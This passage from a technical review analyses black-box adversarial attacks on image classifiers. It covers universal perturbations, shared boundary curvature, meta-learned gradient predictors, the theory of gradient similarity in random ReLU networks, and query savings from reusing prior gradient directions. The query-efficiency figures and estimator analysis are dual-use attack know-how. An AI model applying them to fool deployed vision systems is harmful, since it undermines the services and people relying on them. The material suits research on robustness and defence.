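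To test this, they took n validation images and, for each image x, found the smallest l2 change r(x) that alters its label. This change meets the boundary at a right angle, so dividing r(x) by its length gives a unit normal, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary near that image. The two classes have equal scores on the boundary, so the normal is parallel to the gradient of the difference between their scores. According to a later review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, r(x) also lies close to the direction of the loss gradient at x in most networks, because the loss is nearly linear over that short distance. The normals are therefore a reasonable substitute for input gradients.

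They made the n normals the columns of a matrix with d rows, where d is about 150,000 for CaffeNet, and computed its singular values. Each squared singular value is the total squared length of the columns along one of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures the most. Every column has length 1, so the squares add up to n. The first singular value would be √n and the rest zero if all the normals lay on one line, and every singular value would be 1 if the normals were perpendicular to one another.

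The singular values of the real normals decayed quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors decayed slowly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that most of the normals lie near a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions. To check this, they drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, which make up less than 0.1% of the dimensions. Adding it to images that they had not used to compute the singular vectors fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. This is almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector, but less than half the rate for the optimised perturbation.

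### Why a shared subspace is weaker than a high cosine

Gradients can share a small subspace and still point in completely different directions within it. Take a linear classifier with four classes, A to D, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The classifier picks the class whose weight vector has the largest inner product with the picture. For a picture of class A whose closest rival is B, the most direct way to change the label is to move along w(B) − w(A). The corresponding directions for all pictures lie in a space of only three dimensions, however many pixels there are, but their cosines with w(B) − w(A) vary widely:

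| Second picture | Direction that changes its label | Cosine with w(B) − w(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, closest rival B | w(B) − w(A) | 1 |
| Class A, closest rival C | w(C) − w(A) | 0.5 |
| Class C, closest rival D | w(D) − w(C) | 0 |
| Class B, closest rival A | w(A) − w(B) | −1 |

An attacker who reused the direction w(B) − w(A) on an image of class B would make the classifier more certain of the correct label. This problem does not show up in the singular values, because reversing the sign of a column leaves them unchanged. During a single attack, the original class stays the same and the closest competing class often does too, so this causes less disagreement between the gradients at successive steps.

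If gradients point in random directions within a 100-dimensional subspace, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√100 = 0.1 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. That magnitude is about 40 times the typical value for random vectors in 150,000 dimensions, but far below the 0.9 between gradients at successive steps of an NES attack. A gradient copied from another image would account for about 1% of the new gradient's squared length, compared with 81% for the gradient from the previous step.

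Knowing the subspace would still be very useful. If the new gradient lay entirely inside it, an attacker could recover the whole gradient by measuring the slope along 100 perpendicular directions, using 101 queries instead of about 150,000. An attacker can therefore use earlier images to choose which directions to test, but must query the new image to find how much of each direction to use and with which sign.

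### Shared directions of curvature

Shared normals do not fully explain universal perturbations either. If the boundary near each picture is a single flat surface, moving along v brings some pictures closer to the surface and takes others farther from it, and no picture can change its label under both v and −v. A random vector is as likely to be v as −v, so on average it can fool the classifier on at most half of the pictures. The 38% from the CaffeNet test is within this limit.

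In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) considered flat decision boundaries whose normals lie near a subspace of m dimensions. They proved that there is a single vector v, with length proportional to √m, such that adding either v or −v changes the label for most pictures. For a linear classifier, m is at most the number of classes minus one. In deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and they judged the bound too loose to explain why universal perturbations can be so small.

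Their alternative explanation is curvature. Suppose the boundary bends around the picture like part of a circle of radius R, and its nearest point is at distance 1. The picture is then at distance R − 1 from the circle's centre. By Pythagoras's theorem, a sideways move of length t, at right angles to the shortest route, reaches the circle when

t² = R² − (R − 1)² = 2R − 1

With R = 10, t is about 4.4. Moving sideways takes a longer step than moving directly, but it crosses the boundary in both directions, so the sign of v no longer matters. Such a move would never reach a flat boundary. If the boundary bends this way along the same v at most images, v is a universal perturbation even if it is perpendicular to the gradient at all of them. The theorem for the curved case therefore makes no assumption about the normals.

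To find such directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet and 100 CIFAR-10 training images. At the boundary point nearest each image, they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary bends in every direction. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. For 1,000 new images, the boundary also bent towards the image along most of these directions, as long as the researchers kept only a few.

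Random vectors from this curved subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools it on most of them. Random vectors from the subspace of leading normals did considerably worse. With a single flat boundary the rate could not exceed one half, so the 85% is good evidence that curvature matters, at least in this small network. For CaffeNet, the evidence is a set of plotted cross-sections of the boundary. They show very little curvature along random directions but strong curvature along a universal perturbation from the 2016 procedure, even though that procedure does not search for curvature. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also conclude that most of the squared length of universal perturbations lies in shared, highly curved directions.

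Universal perturbations are therefore only weak evidence that different images have similar gradients. A vector can change the classification of a new image because the decision boundary bends there, even when the vector has almost no component along that image's gradient. Neither study reports the average cosine between the boundary normals at two images, which would test the similarity directly. Shared curvature may even make it harder to reuse gradients within a single attack, because the gradient turns fastest when an image moves in a direction of high curvature.

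### Attacks that learn from earlier images

Most black-box attacks start each image without using anything learned from previous ones. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) still describes the usual aim as producing independent perturbations with as few queries as possible. A few attacks do use information from earlier images, which they learn either from the target model or from other models.

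Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict input gradients from images. They trained it on 10,000 images and the exact gradients of several classifiers that they could inspect. For an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, these classifiers were VGG-13, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt to a new task from a few examples. Each classifier counted as a separate task, so the predictor learned to adjust quickly to an unfamiliar classifier.

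For most of the attack's steps, the predictor supplies the gradient and the attacker needs no queries to estimate it. At every fifth step on CIFAR-10, the attacker measures the slope along the 500 pixel values with the largest entries in the previous gradient. This takes two queries per value, 1,000 in total, and the attacker retrains the predictor on the measured slopes. The table compares average queries in untargeted attacks, with success rates in brackets. AutoZOOM is a successor to ZOO that uses fewer queries, and the last column is the attack from *Prior Convictions*, which reuses estimates from earlier steps on the same image.

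| Target model | Meta attack | AutoZOOM | Reuse within one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 749 (100%) | 2,412 (100%) | 3,771 (73%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,583 (94%) | 3,112 (100%) | 4,491 (91%) |
| VGG-19, tiny-ImageNet (reduced pictures) | 3,278 (99%) | 8,904 (100%) | 9,159 (78%) |
| ResNet-34, tiny-ImageNet | 3,268 (99%) | 9,770 (100%) | 9,978 (73%) |

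The advantage is less clear for targeted attacks. Against VGG-19, the meta attack averaged 11,498 queries to AutoZOOM's 53,778, but it succeeded on only 54% of images, compared with 87% for AutoZOOM. The MNIST figure is also uncertain, because Du and colleagues give 1,103 queries for the untargeted attack in a later comparison.

Only part of the reduction in queries comes from training on earlier images. When Du and colleagues started from a predictor with random weights and trained it only during the attack, the attack still fooled the target model on many images. Training the predictor beforehand reduced the number of queries by about 30% on average and raised the success rate by about 7%. The rest of the advantage must come from other parts of the method, such as retraining on the current image and measuring only a few hundred pixel values.

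The predictor computes a new prediction from each image rather than applying one image's gradient to another. What it learns seems fairly general, since a predictor trained on CIFAR-10 needed only 8% to 11% more queries on tiny-ImageNet than one trained on tiny-ImageNet itself. On MNIST, however, a predictor trained on the gradients of a single other model needed no fewer queries than one with random weights (1,899 against 1,721), though it succeeded more often.

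*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) tested retraining an attacker's local models on labels from the target. The attacker can inspect its several local models and starts each attack from an adversarial example built on them. During the attack, the target labels many altered pictures. Suya and colleagues added these pictures and labels to the training data and retrained the local models after every 50 images on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10, to try to give later attacks better starting examples. The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example in targeted attacks on ordinary networks.

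| Dataset | Attack on the target | Fixed local models | Retrained local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST | NES | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 340 | 427 |

Retraining saved about a third of the queries on MNIST but increased the number needed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the share of local adversarial examples that immediately fooled the target fell from 65.6% to 19.7% with AutoZOOM and to 40.7% with NES. Suya and colleagues suspect that the images from an attack are too similar to their starting image to be good training data, but they did not establish the cause. They did not try the experiment on ImageNet because it required too many resources.

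The same study reports much larger reductions in queries when the attacker can choose which images to attack. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoZOOM needed 26,336 queries to find ten further adversarial examples when it attacked images in random order, but 1,248 when it started with the images that the network was closest to misclassifying, as measured by one initial query per image. The attack needs fewer queries because it starts with easy images, and it does not share gradient information between them.

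Other attacks have had more success with updated local models. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) also adjusts a local model using the target's outputs, and reports that the adjusted model remains useful on new images. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) trains a substitute on queries from attacks on many other networks, then adapts it to the target and uses it in place of the target for some queries.

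Later work has largely moved from predicting gradients to learning perturbations. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) learns a distribution of perturbations. It lists only one earlier black-box attempt to exploit similarity between examples, the attack by Du and colleagues. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a related method, CG-Attack, which keeps some of the parameters learned on other models and updates the rest with queries to the target.

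An attack can also start from a universal perturbation. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) built one using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and used it to begin a hard-label attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the attacks succeeded within 12 queries, so the perturbation must have worked almost unaided on those images. The remaining images took nearly all of the queries.

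Such results may overstate what an attacker could do against an unfamiliar model. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that attacks of this kind often rely on information a true black-box attacker would lack, such as the target's training data or number of classes.

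## Why nearby inputs have similar gradients

If a loss surface curves gently, its gradient can turn only slowly as the input changes, and simple geometry limits the angle it can turn. But the loss surfaces of most image classifiers consist of nearly flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the gradient jumps. Theorems about networks with random weights show that gradients at nearby inputs can still be almost identical, but that depth can destroy this similarity. There is much less theory about trained networks, which are the ones attackers face.

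### A bound from smoothness

Let g be the gradient at a picture, with length G, and let g′ be the gradient at another picture a distance r away. Because the smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradient can change,

‖g′ − g‖ ≤ Lr

Draw g and g′ as two arrows from the same starting point. The tip of g′ must lie inside a circle of radius Lr around the tip of g. If Lr is less than G, the circle does not reach the starting point, and the arrow that turns furthest away from g just touches the circle's edge. A line that touches a circle is perpendicular to the radius at that point. The starting point, the tip of g and the touching point therefore form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is G, and the side opposite the angle between the arrows is Lr. The sine of the largest possible angle is Lr/G, which gives

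cos(g, g′) ≥ √(1 − (Lr/G)²)

If the gradient changes by 10% of its length, the cosine between the original and changed gradients is at least 0.995. A cosine of 0.9, which is typical along NES attack paths, requires a much larger change of at least √(1 − 0.81), or 44%, of the gradient's length.

The bound fails where the gradient is small. If Lr is greater than G, the circle contains the starting point and g′ can point in any direction, including the opposite one. This can happen near a peak or a flat part of the loss surface, where even a slight change in the gradient is large compared with its size.

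### Linear regions and their borders

Many image classifiers consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units), which replace a negative weighted sum with zero, as in the four-filter network described earlier. A unit with a positive sum is active. For a network with one layer of such units, Andriushchenko and Flammarion write out the gradient of the output. In simplified form, if unit i has incoming weights w(i) and outgoing weight u(i), the gradient is

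∇z(x) = the sum of u(i) w(i) over the active units

The picture affects this sum only by determining which units are active. As long as no unit switches on or off, the gradient stays exactly the same. All pictures with the same set of active units form a linear region, and crossing its border adds a term to the sum or removes one. Deeper ReLU networks also have regions with constant gradients, but there one unit switching on or off can affect many terms.

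The gradient jumps at a border, so no finite L exists and the smoothness bound does not apply. The jump can still be small. Suppose a network has 5,000 active units with random weights of similar size. Each unit contributes one term to the gradient, and these terms are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient is about √5,000, or 71, times as long as one term. Crossing a border adds or removes one term, which changes the gradient by about 1.4% of its length. Turning such a gradient far takes many crossings, unless a few units have much larger weights than the rest, as in the small network whose edge-detecting filter caused catastrophic overfitting.

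### From class scores to the loss

An attacker usually climbs the loss, whose gradient changes even inside a linear region. The network computes a score z(k) for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities p(k) by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. For the logarithmic loss described earlier, known as cross-entropy, the gradient is

∇f = the sum over all wrong classes k of p(k) × (∇z(k) − ∇z(correct))

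With only two classes, A (correct) and B, the sum has a single term:

∇f = (1 − p) × (∇z(B) − ∇z(A))

where p is the probability of A. Inside a linear region, the vector in the second bracket is fixed, so the gradient changes only in length. As an attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient becomes 50 times longer while the cosine stays at 1. The smoothness bound guarantees nothing here, because the change is 49 times the original length, yet an old estimate of the direction remains perfectly accurate.

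A third class C adds a second term, so the gradient's direction depends on the ratio of B's probability to C's. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with perpendicular weight vectors, suppose A has a probability of 0.90, B 0.09 and C 0.01. The gradient then points mainly along w(B) − w(A). If B and C swap probabilities, it points mainly along w(C) − w(A), and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.65. The cosine falls to 0.5, its value in the earlier example, only if B has all of the remaining probability at one input and C has all of it at the other.

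In this classifier, following the gradient to increase the loss makes such a swap less likely, because each step raises the leading competitor's score more than the other's and so widens the lead. If B starts barely ahead of C, the gradient turns by about 30 degrees over the whole attack as B comes to dominate it. With 1,000 classes and 999 almost tied competitors, it turns by only about 45 degrees, because every term in the sum contains −w(A). None of this is guaranteed in real networks, because the gradients of their class scores are neither perpendicular nor constant.

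### Random networks with nearly constant gradients

Deep networks have very many regions, so the cosine depends on how many borders a step crosses and how much each crossing changes the gradient. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, worked this out for networks with random weights. Their network has d inputs, ℓ hidden layers and one output, and every unit receives signals from all units in the previous layer. The units have no biases (constants added to the weighted sums), and the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. The number of hidden layers stays fixed as the layers become wider.

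The theorem concerns any fixed input of length √d. With high probability, the gradient there has length at least 1/2^(ℓ+1). At every other input within a distance

R = √d(min) / (ℓ log d(max))^(80ℓ)

the gradient differs from it by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the layers widen. Here d(min) and d(max) are the smallest and largest numbers of units in any layer, counting the input. Since the change becomes negligible compared with the gradient's length, the two-arrow argument makes the cosine approach 1 throughout the ball. The radius R grows without limit as the network widens, whereas changing the sign of the output takes a move of roughly fixed length. A single step along the gradient is therefore enough to find an adversarial example.

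The proof first shows that the gradient at the fixed input is not too short. The gradient is a product of weight matrices in which the row for each inactive unit is set to zero. Because the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, these rows can be treated as if they were picked by fair coin flips. Standard results on random matrices then give a lower bound on the product's length.

Next, Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient between two inputs into ℓ parts, one for each hidden layer. Each part contains only the units in its layer that switch on or off between the inputs. At the original input, few units have sums close to zero, so a small change to the input can switch only a small share of the units. The weights in later layers are random and do not give the switched units extra influence, so each part stays small.

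This has to hold for infinitely many inputs in the ball at once. The usual method is to prove it on a fine grid and show that little can change between grid points, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues therefore build each grid at the narrowest layer the signal has passed through so far, where the ball's image has the fewest dimensions.

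The theorem describes a limit and says little about networks of practical size. It requires

d(min) ≥ (Cℓ log d(max))^(240ℓ) × log(1/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer, equal widths, C = 1 and the last factor set to 1, each layer would need about 10^780 units. The exponents are probably far larger than necessary, but the theorem cannot predict a cosine for Inception v3.

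*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width relative to input dimension and allows many other activation functions. It proves a weaker form of linearity, which holds only along the line through the input in the direction of its gradient. The output changes almost linearly along that line, so the slope in the original gradient's direction mostly persists. The gradient's components in other directions could still change. If they grew large, the cosine similarity between the original and new gradients would fall, even though a step in the original direction would remain useful.

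### Gradients that shatter with depth

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that nearby inputs can have very different gradients in deep random networks. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually as the input increased, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours. The gradient looked much less like white noise in a 50-layer network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

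Their explanation counts paths. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each layer, and it contributes the product of its weights to the gradient if all its units are active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs is therefore the number of paths active at both, divided by the number active at each one. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each input activates half of the units in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs, as if by independent coin flips. Only half of the units active at one input are then also active at the other, and over L layers the correlation falls to

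1/2^L

which is below 0.001 after ten layers.

A skip connection carries part of the gradient past the layer unchanged. If this part and the layer's own part contribute equally, each layer multiplies the correlation by the average of 1 and 1/2, giving (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially. Most such networks also use batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each unit's values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over a batch of inputs. The signal carried by the skip connections grows from layer to layer, so each normalized layer contributes a smaller share than the one before, and the correlation falls only as about 1/√L. For a 100-layer network with skip connections, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1.

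They found similar patterns in convolutional networks on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 photographs. The gradients at different photographs became less related as the networks got deeper, and this happened much faster without skip connections. The photographs were unrelated, so the result does not measure how the gradient changes over an attack step.

### Distance, depth and normalization

The coin-flip assumption suits inputs that are far apart. A ReLU unit without a bias is active for all inputs on one side of a boundary through the origin. If two inputs are at an angle θ (in radians), a randomly placed boundary separates them with probability θ/π. The share of active units that stay active is therefore

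1 − θ/π

which *Quadrature-based features for kernel approximation* (2018) lists as a known formula for random networks of unlimited width. At 90 degrees the share is a half, the value that Balduzzi and colleagues used, and for nearby inputs it is close to 1.

Multiplying these shares over all layers gives an estimate of the cosine between the gradients. The angle itself changes from layer to layer, according to a formula that Bartlett and colleagues use:

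cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ

The table shows the results of both formulas for very wide random networks. The steps start from a photograph with an l2 length of 196, which is typical for ImageNet with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and are perpendicular to the photograph when it is treated as a vector. The step lengths, 0.3 and 4.0, are the two compared earlier for NES. The last column shows the results when the two signals are perpendicular in every layer, as the coin-flip assumption implies.

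| Hidden layers | Step of 0.3 | Step of 4.0 | Perpendicular inputs | Perpendicular in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Even in a 50-layer network, gradients can stay similar over an attack step and be unrelated between distant images. The estimate also differs from the smoothness bound at short distances. In one random ReLU layer, halving the step halves the gap between the cosine and 1, whereas the smoothness bound on that gap falls to about a quarter.

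The last two columns differ because the angle between two inputs' signals shrinks with depth in a plain random network, as *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) confirms in simulations. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) therefore objects that the input pairs assumed by Balduzzi and colleagues are common with batch normalization but not without it. In extremely deep networks, the angle shrinks so much that the output hardly depends on the input. Bartlett and colleagues prove this for very wide networks with at least d³ layers. An attacker would have almost no gradient to follow in such a network.

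Batch normalization can separate even close inputs. The angle formula gives perpendicular inputs a cosine of 1/π, or 0.32, after a ReLU layer, because all the layer's outputs are zero or positive. Subtracting the average removes this shared part, and rescaling enlarges what remains. By a rough calculation for wide random layers, the squared distance between two close signals grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/π), about 1.47, per layer. Over 24 layers the distance grows about a hundredfold, enough to make a 1% difference as large as the signal. This probably explains why the 24-layer network of Balduzzi and colleagues, which also subtracted averages, had unrelated gradients at inputs only 0.016 apart. Skip connections slow this growth by carrying the earlier signal forward.

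For a random single-layer convolutional network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches, however large the box, because half of the active units stay active by chance even when the noise overwhelms the picture. When the box is small compared with the patches, their bound is close to 1. Deeper networks have no such minimum because the losses of alignment multiply across layers, but the short distance between the inputs keeps the loss at each layer small. This fits the alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, which uses both skip connections and batch normalization.

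### Smoothing by wide probes

A black-box attacker queries two pictures, a distance h on either side of the current one along v. The symmetric finite difference is the average slope along v over the segment between them, rather than the slope at a single point. Fluctuations much shorter than the segment largely cancel in this average.

For example, the loss f(x) = x + a sin(x/a) has slope 1 + cos(x/a), which swings between 0 and 2 over a distance of about 3a. With h = 10a, however, the finite difference always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so an attacker who uses this large a step gets nearly the same slope estimate everywhere.

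NES does this in all directions at once, because the gradient of its smoothed loss is the average of the gradients at the noisy pictures. Averaging over noise of width σ turns the jumps in the gradient at region borders into gradual changes, so the smoothed loss has a finite L even for a ReLU network. If no gradient is longer than K, L is at most about 0.8K/σ. Moving the picture a short distance r changes the average only slightly, because the old and new clouds of noisy pictures mostly overlap and only the part that does not overlap can change the average.

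If the averaged gradient's length is about K, this L guarantees a cosine of at least 0.9 for steps up to about 0.55σ. Wu and colleagues used a σ of about 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee covers steps up to about 0.03, a tenth of the step in the l2 NES attacks. The guarantee is too weak to explain the similarity over attack steps because it must hold even in the worst case, where all the change happens at a single border directly across the attack's path. Borders in a real network lie at many distances and angles, so averaging over them probably helps more than the guarantee implies.

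### What remains unexplained in trained networks

These results on random weights may not hold for trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around their inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues expected gradients to shatter less as training proceeds, but did not prove it. But Wu and colleagues took the benefit of averaging as a sign that ordinary trained networks still have somewhat shattered gradients. Catastrophic overfitting shows that the similarity can disappear even after training has preserved it for many epochs.

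Very deep networks are easier to train when their gradients start out similar across nearby inputs, so successful networks may be partly selected for this property. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this by arranging the initial weights in mirrored pairs, which makes a ReLU network exactly linear before training. On CIFAR-10, these networks performed about as well as networks with skip connections at depths approaching 200 layers, while plain networks got steadily worse with depth. This helps to explain why successful deep networks begin training with similar gradients, but it doesn't explain why the gradients would stay similar during training.

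*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) describes an earlier theorem by Melamed and others that partly links random and trained networks. If the training data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input, gradient components outside this subspace stay close to their initial values during training. In a two-layer network, this happens because each update to a unit's incoming weights is a weighted sum of training examples, so it cannot change the weights outside the subspace. There, the gradient is still a sum of random weight vectors over the active units, and it should change little between nearby inputs that activate nearly the same units.

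It is unclear how much of an image classifier's gradient this argument covers. Photographs only roughly lie in a linear subspace, and Melamed and Caruana applied the argument to text. In their 32,000-dimensional representation of film reviews, the first 6,000 directions contained practically all the variation. The argument also does not cover the gradient's components inside the subspace, which training changes.

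Montanari and Wu mention another theorem, which proves that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable to small input changes when the number of training examples is at most about √d. For an Inception v3 input, that is 518 pictures, far fewer than in the ImageNet training set. The theorem also covers only vulnerability, and catastrophic overfitting showed that a network can be vulnerable without having similar gradients at nearby inputs. None of these results predicts the cosine of 0.9 measured along NES attacks or covers the attention layers of vision transformers.

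## How many queries a reused direction can save

Reusing an old gradient estimate can save an attacker many queries, but the savings depend heavily on the length of the attack's steps. A calculation of the savings starts from the best estimate an attacker can make without a prior, then adds one old direction and follows it from step to step.

### The best estimate without a prior

Suppose an attacker measures the slope of the loss along k directions, with k far smaller than the number of dimensions d. Infinitely many gradients fit those k slopes. If an image consists of only three numbers, for example, slopes of 3 and 4 along the first two axes fit the gradients (3, 4, 12), (3, 4, −12) and (3, 4, 0) equally well. Least squares, a standard signal-processing method, gives the shortest vector that fits, here (3, 4, 0). The attacker has no reason to expect a positive rather than a negative value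 on the third axis, so guessing one would gain nothing on average and would make the measured part a smaller share of the estimate. If the true gradient is (3, 4, 12), the cosine between it and the estimate is 5/13, or 0.38.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues show that least squares is optimal in two settings. If the attacker measures d slopes with Gaussian noise, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. If k is much smaller than d, it has the smallest error of any estimator that reproduces all the measured slopes, a result they take from earlier work. Cheng and colleagues describe the same limit geometrically. The best direction for a step is the projection of the gradient onto the space of measured directions. To step outside that space, the attacker would need another query to measure the slope in the new direction, and could then do at least as well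 by adding that direction to the space and projecting the gradient onto it.

NES computes almost the same thing. Let the k directions be the rows of a matrix A, so that the measured slopes are y = Ag. The two estimates are

NES: Aᵀy

least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES multiplies each direction by its slope and adds the results, which counts some of the gradient twice when two directions overlap. The matrix AAᵀ holds the inner products of the directions, and its inverse corrects for the overlap. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, AAᵀ is the identity matrix, and the estimates with and without the correction are equal. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the correction should be slight.

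The bound Ilyas and colleagues give for this difference is much weaker than their conclusion. They take the inner product of each estimate with the true gradient and report that, for d = 300,000, the two inner products differ by at most 1/2 of the gradient's squared length with 10 queries and at most 5/4 of it with 100. But the least-squares inner product is the squared length of a projection of the gradient, so it cannot exceed the gradient's squared length, and the NES inner product is never negative. The difference therefore cannot exceed the squared length, and the bound of 5/4 adds no information. With 10 queries, the inner product averages only 10/d, or 0.000033, of the squared length, and the bound of 1/2 is 15,000 times larger than that average.

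Most of the excess comes from one line of the proof, which adds up the squares of k slopes but bounds the sum as if there were d of them. Using k instead multiplies the bound by k/d, which brings it down to roughly the size of the quantity it bounds. This is still too loose to show that the estimates agree, but a standard result on random matrices does show it. The eigenvalues of AAᵀ typically lie between about (1 − √(k/d))² and (1 + √(k/d))², so the two inner products differ by at most about 1% with 10 directions and 4% with 100. The conclusion that NES is nearly optimal therefore holds, although the published numbers do not prove it.

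The limit applies only to estimates of the gradient at a single point made without a prior, so it does not cover attacks that don't estimate gradients, such as the random search with square-shaped changes.

### One old direction and many random ones

Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, developed a simple way to use such a prior. Evolutionary strategies are black-box optimisation methods, common in reinforcement learning, that build on the same kind of random-direction estimator as NES. An earlier method, *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018), combined random search with approximate gradients from another source. Meier and colleagues used the optimiser's own previous gradient estimate for this.

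The attacker takes the prior as a direction p of length 1, draws q random directions, and makes them perpendicular to p and to one another. The attacker then measures the slope along all q + 1 directions and combines the results as in the plain estimator. Cheng and colleagues call this estimator PRGF, for prior-guided random gradient-free.

Its accuracy follows from Pythagoras's theorem, as in the case without a prior. Let D be the squared cosine between p and the gradient. The measurement along p captures a share D of the gradient's squared length. The remaining share, 1 − D, lies in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to p, and the q random directions capture on average q/(d − 1) of it. The expected squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient is therefore

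D + (q / (d − 1)) × (1 − D)

for one query more than the q random directions need on their own.

For Inception v3, a prior with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient has D = 0.01. One query along it captures as much of the gradient as about 2,700 queries along random directions.

A useless prior does little harm. If D = 0, the attacker wastes one of q + 1 queries, which with q = 20 lowers the squared cosine by about 5% compared with using all 21 on random directions. The prior breaks even at D = 1/d, where the formula gives (q + 1)/d, the same accuracy as q + 1 random directions. Since 1/d is also the average squared cosine of a random direction, the prior only has to be better than a random guess to help.

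The measured slope along the prior sets the prior's weight in the estimate, so the attacker does not need to know how good the prior is. A prior nearly perpendicular to the gradient has a slope near zero and hardly affects the estimate. If the prior points the wrong way, its slope is negative, which reverses its direction in the estimate. In the earlier four-class example, a direction copied from another picture could have a cosine of −1 with the gradient. One query would have revealed the sign, and reversing the direction would have made it perfectly accurate.

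### Reusing the estimate at every step

An attacker who reuses the previous estimate at every step builds on earlier reuse, because each estimate already contains part of the one before it. To see how much this adds, let r be the cosine between successive gradients, s = q/(d − 1), and C the squared cosine between the previous estimate and the previous gradient. Assume that the errors in the estimate are unrelated to the way the gradient turns. The old estimate then keeps a fraction r of its cosine, so D = r²C, and the squared cosine of the new estimate is

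C(new) = s + (1 − s) r² C

If r stays the same, C settles where the new value equals the old one:

C = s / (1 − r²(1 − s))

When s is small, as it is for ImageNet pictures, this is about 1/(1 − r²) times the squared cosine without a prior. The table shows this gain, the gain at the tenth step of an attack that starts without a prior, and the resulting cosine for 100 random directions on Inception v3. These values come from the formula, not from measurements.

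| Cosine between successive gradients (r) | Gain in squared cosine after settling | Gain at the tenth step | Cosine after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.019 |

At r = 0.9, reusing a direction helps as much per step as using 5.3 times as many random directions. The gain rises steeply as r approaches 1, reaching about 10 at r = 0.95, so a small error in measuring r greatly changes the predicted saving. When r is very high, the gain also takes more steps to build up. At r = 0.99 it can reach 50, but an attack that succeeds after ten steps ends with a gain far below that.

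The extra query reduces these gains slightly. In the settled state, reusing a direction works better than using the same query on another random direction when r² is greater than 1/(q + 1). This means r must exceed about 0.10 when q = 100 random directions per step, and about 0.71 when q = 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend against a very small q.

How much faster the loss rises depends on how the attacker sets the step length. If every step has the same length, the rise is proportional to the cosine, so a 5.3-fold increase in the squared cosine makes the loss rise 2.3 times as fast. If the attacker makes each step proportional to the measured slope, as in the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, a more accurate estimate also makes the step longer, so the loss rises 5.3 times as fast.

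Meier and colleagues also tried keeping several past updates, using one query for each. Under the assumption above, these extra directions would add nothing, because the previous estimate is the gradient's projection onto a space that already included the estimate before it. The slope was zero along every direction in that space perpendicular to the projection. If the gradient then turns in an unrelated direction, those perpendicular directions are no better than random ones. Several old directions can help only if the gradient changes less randomly.

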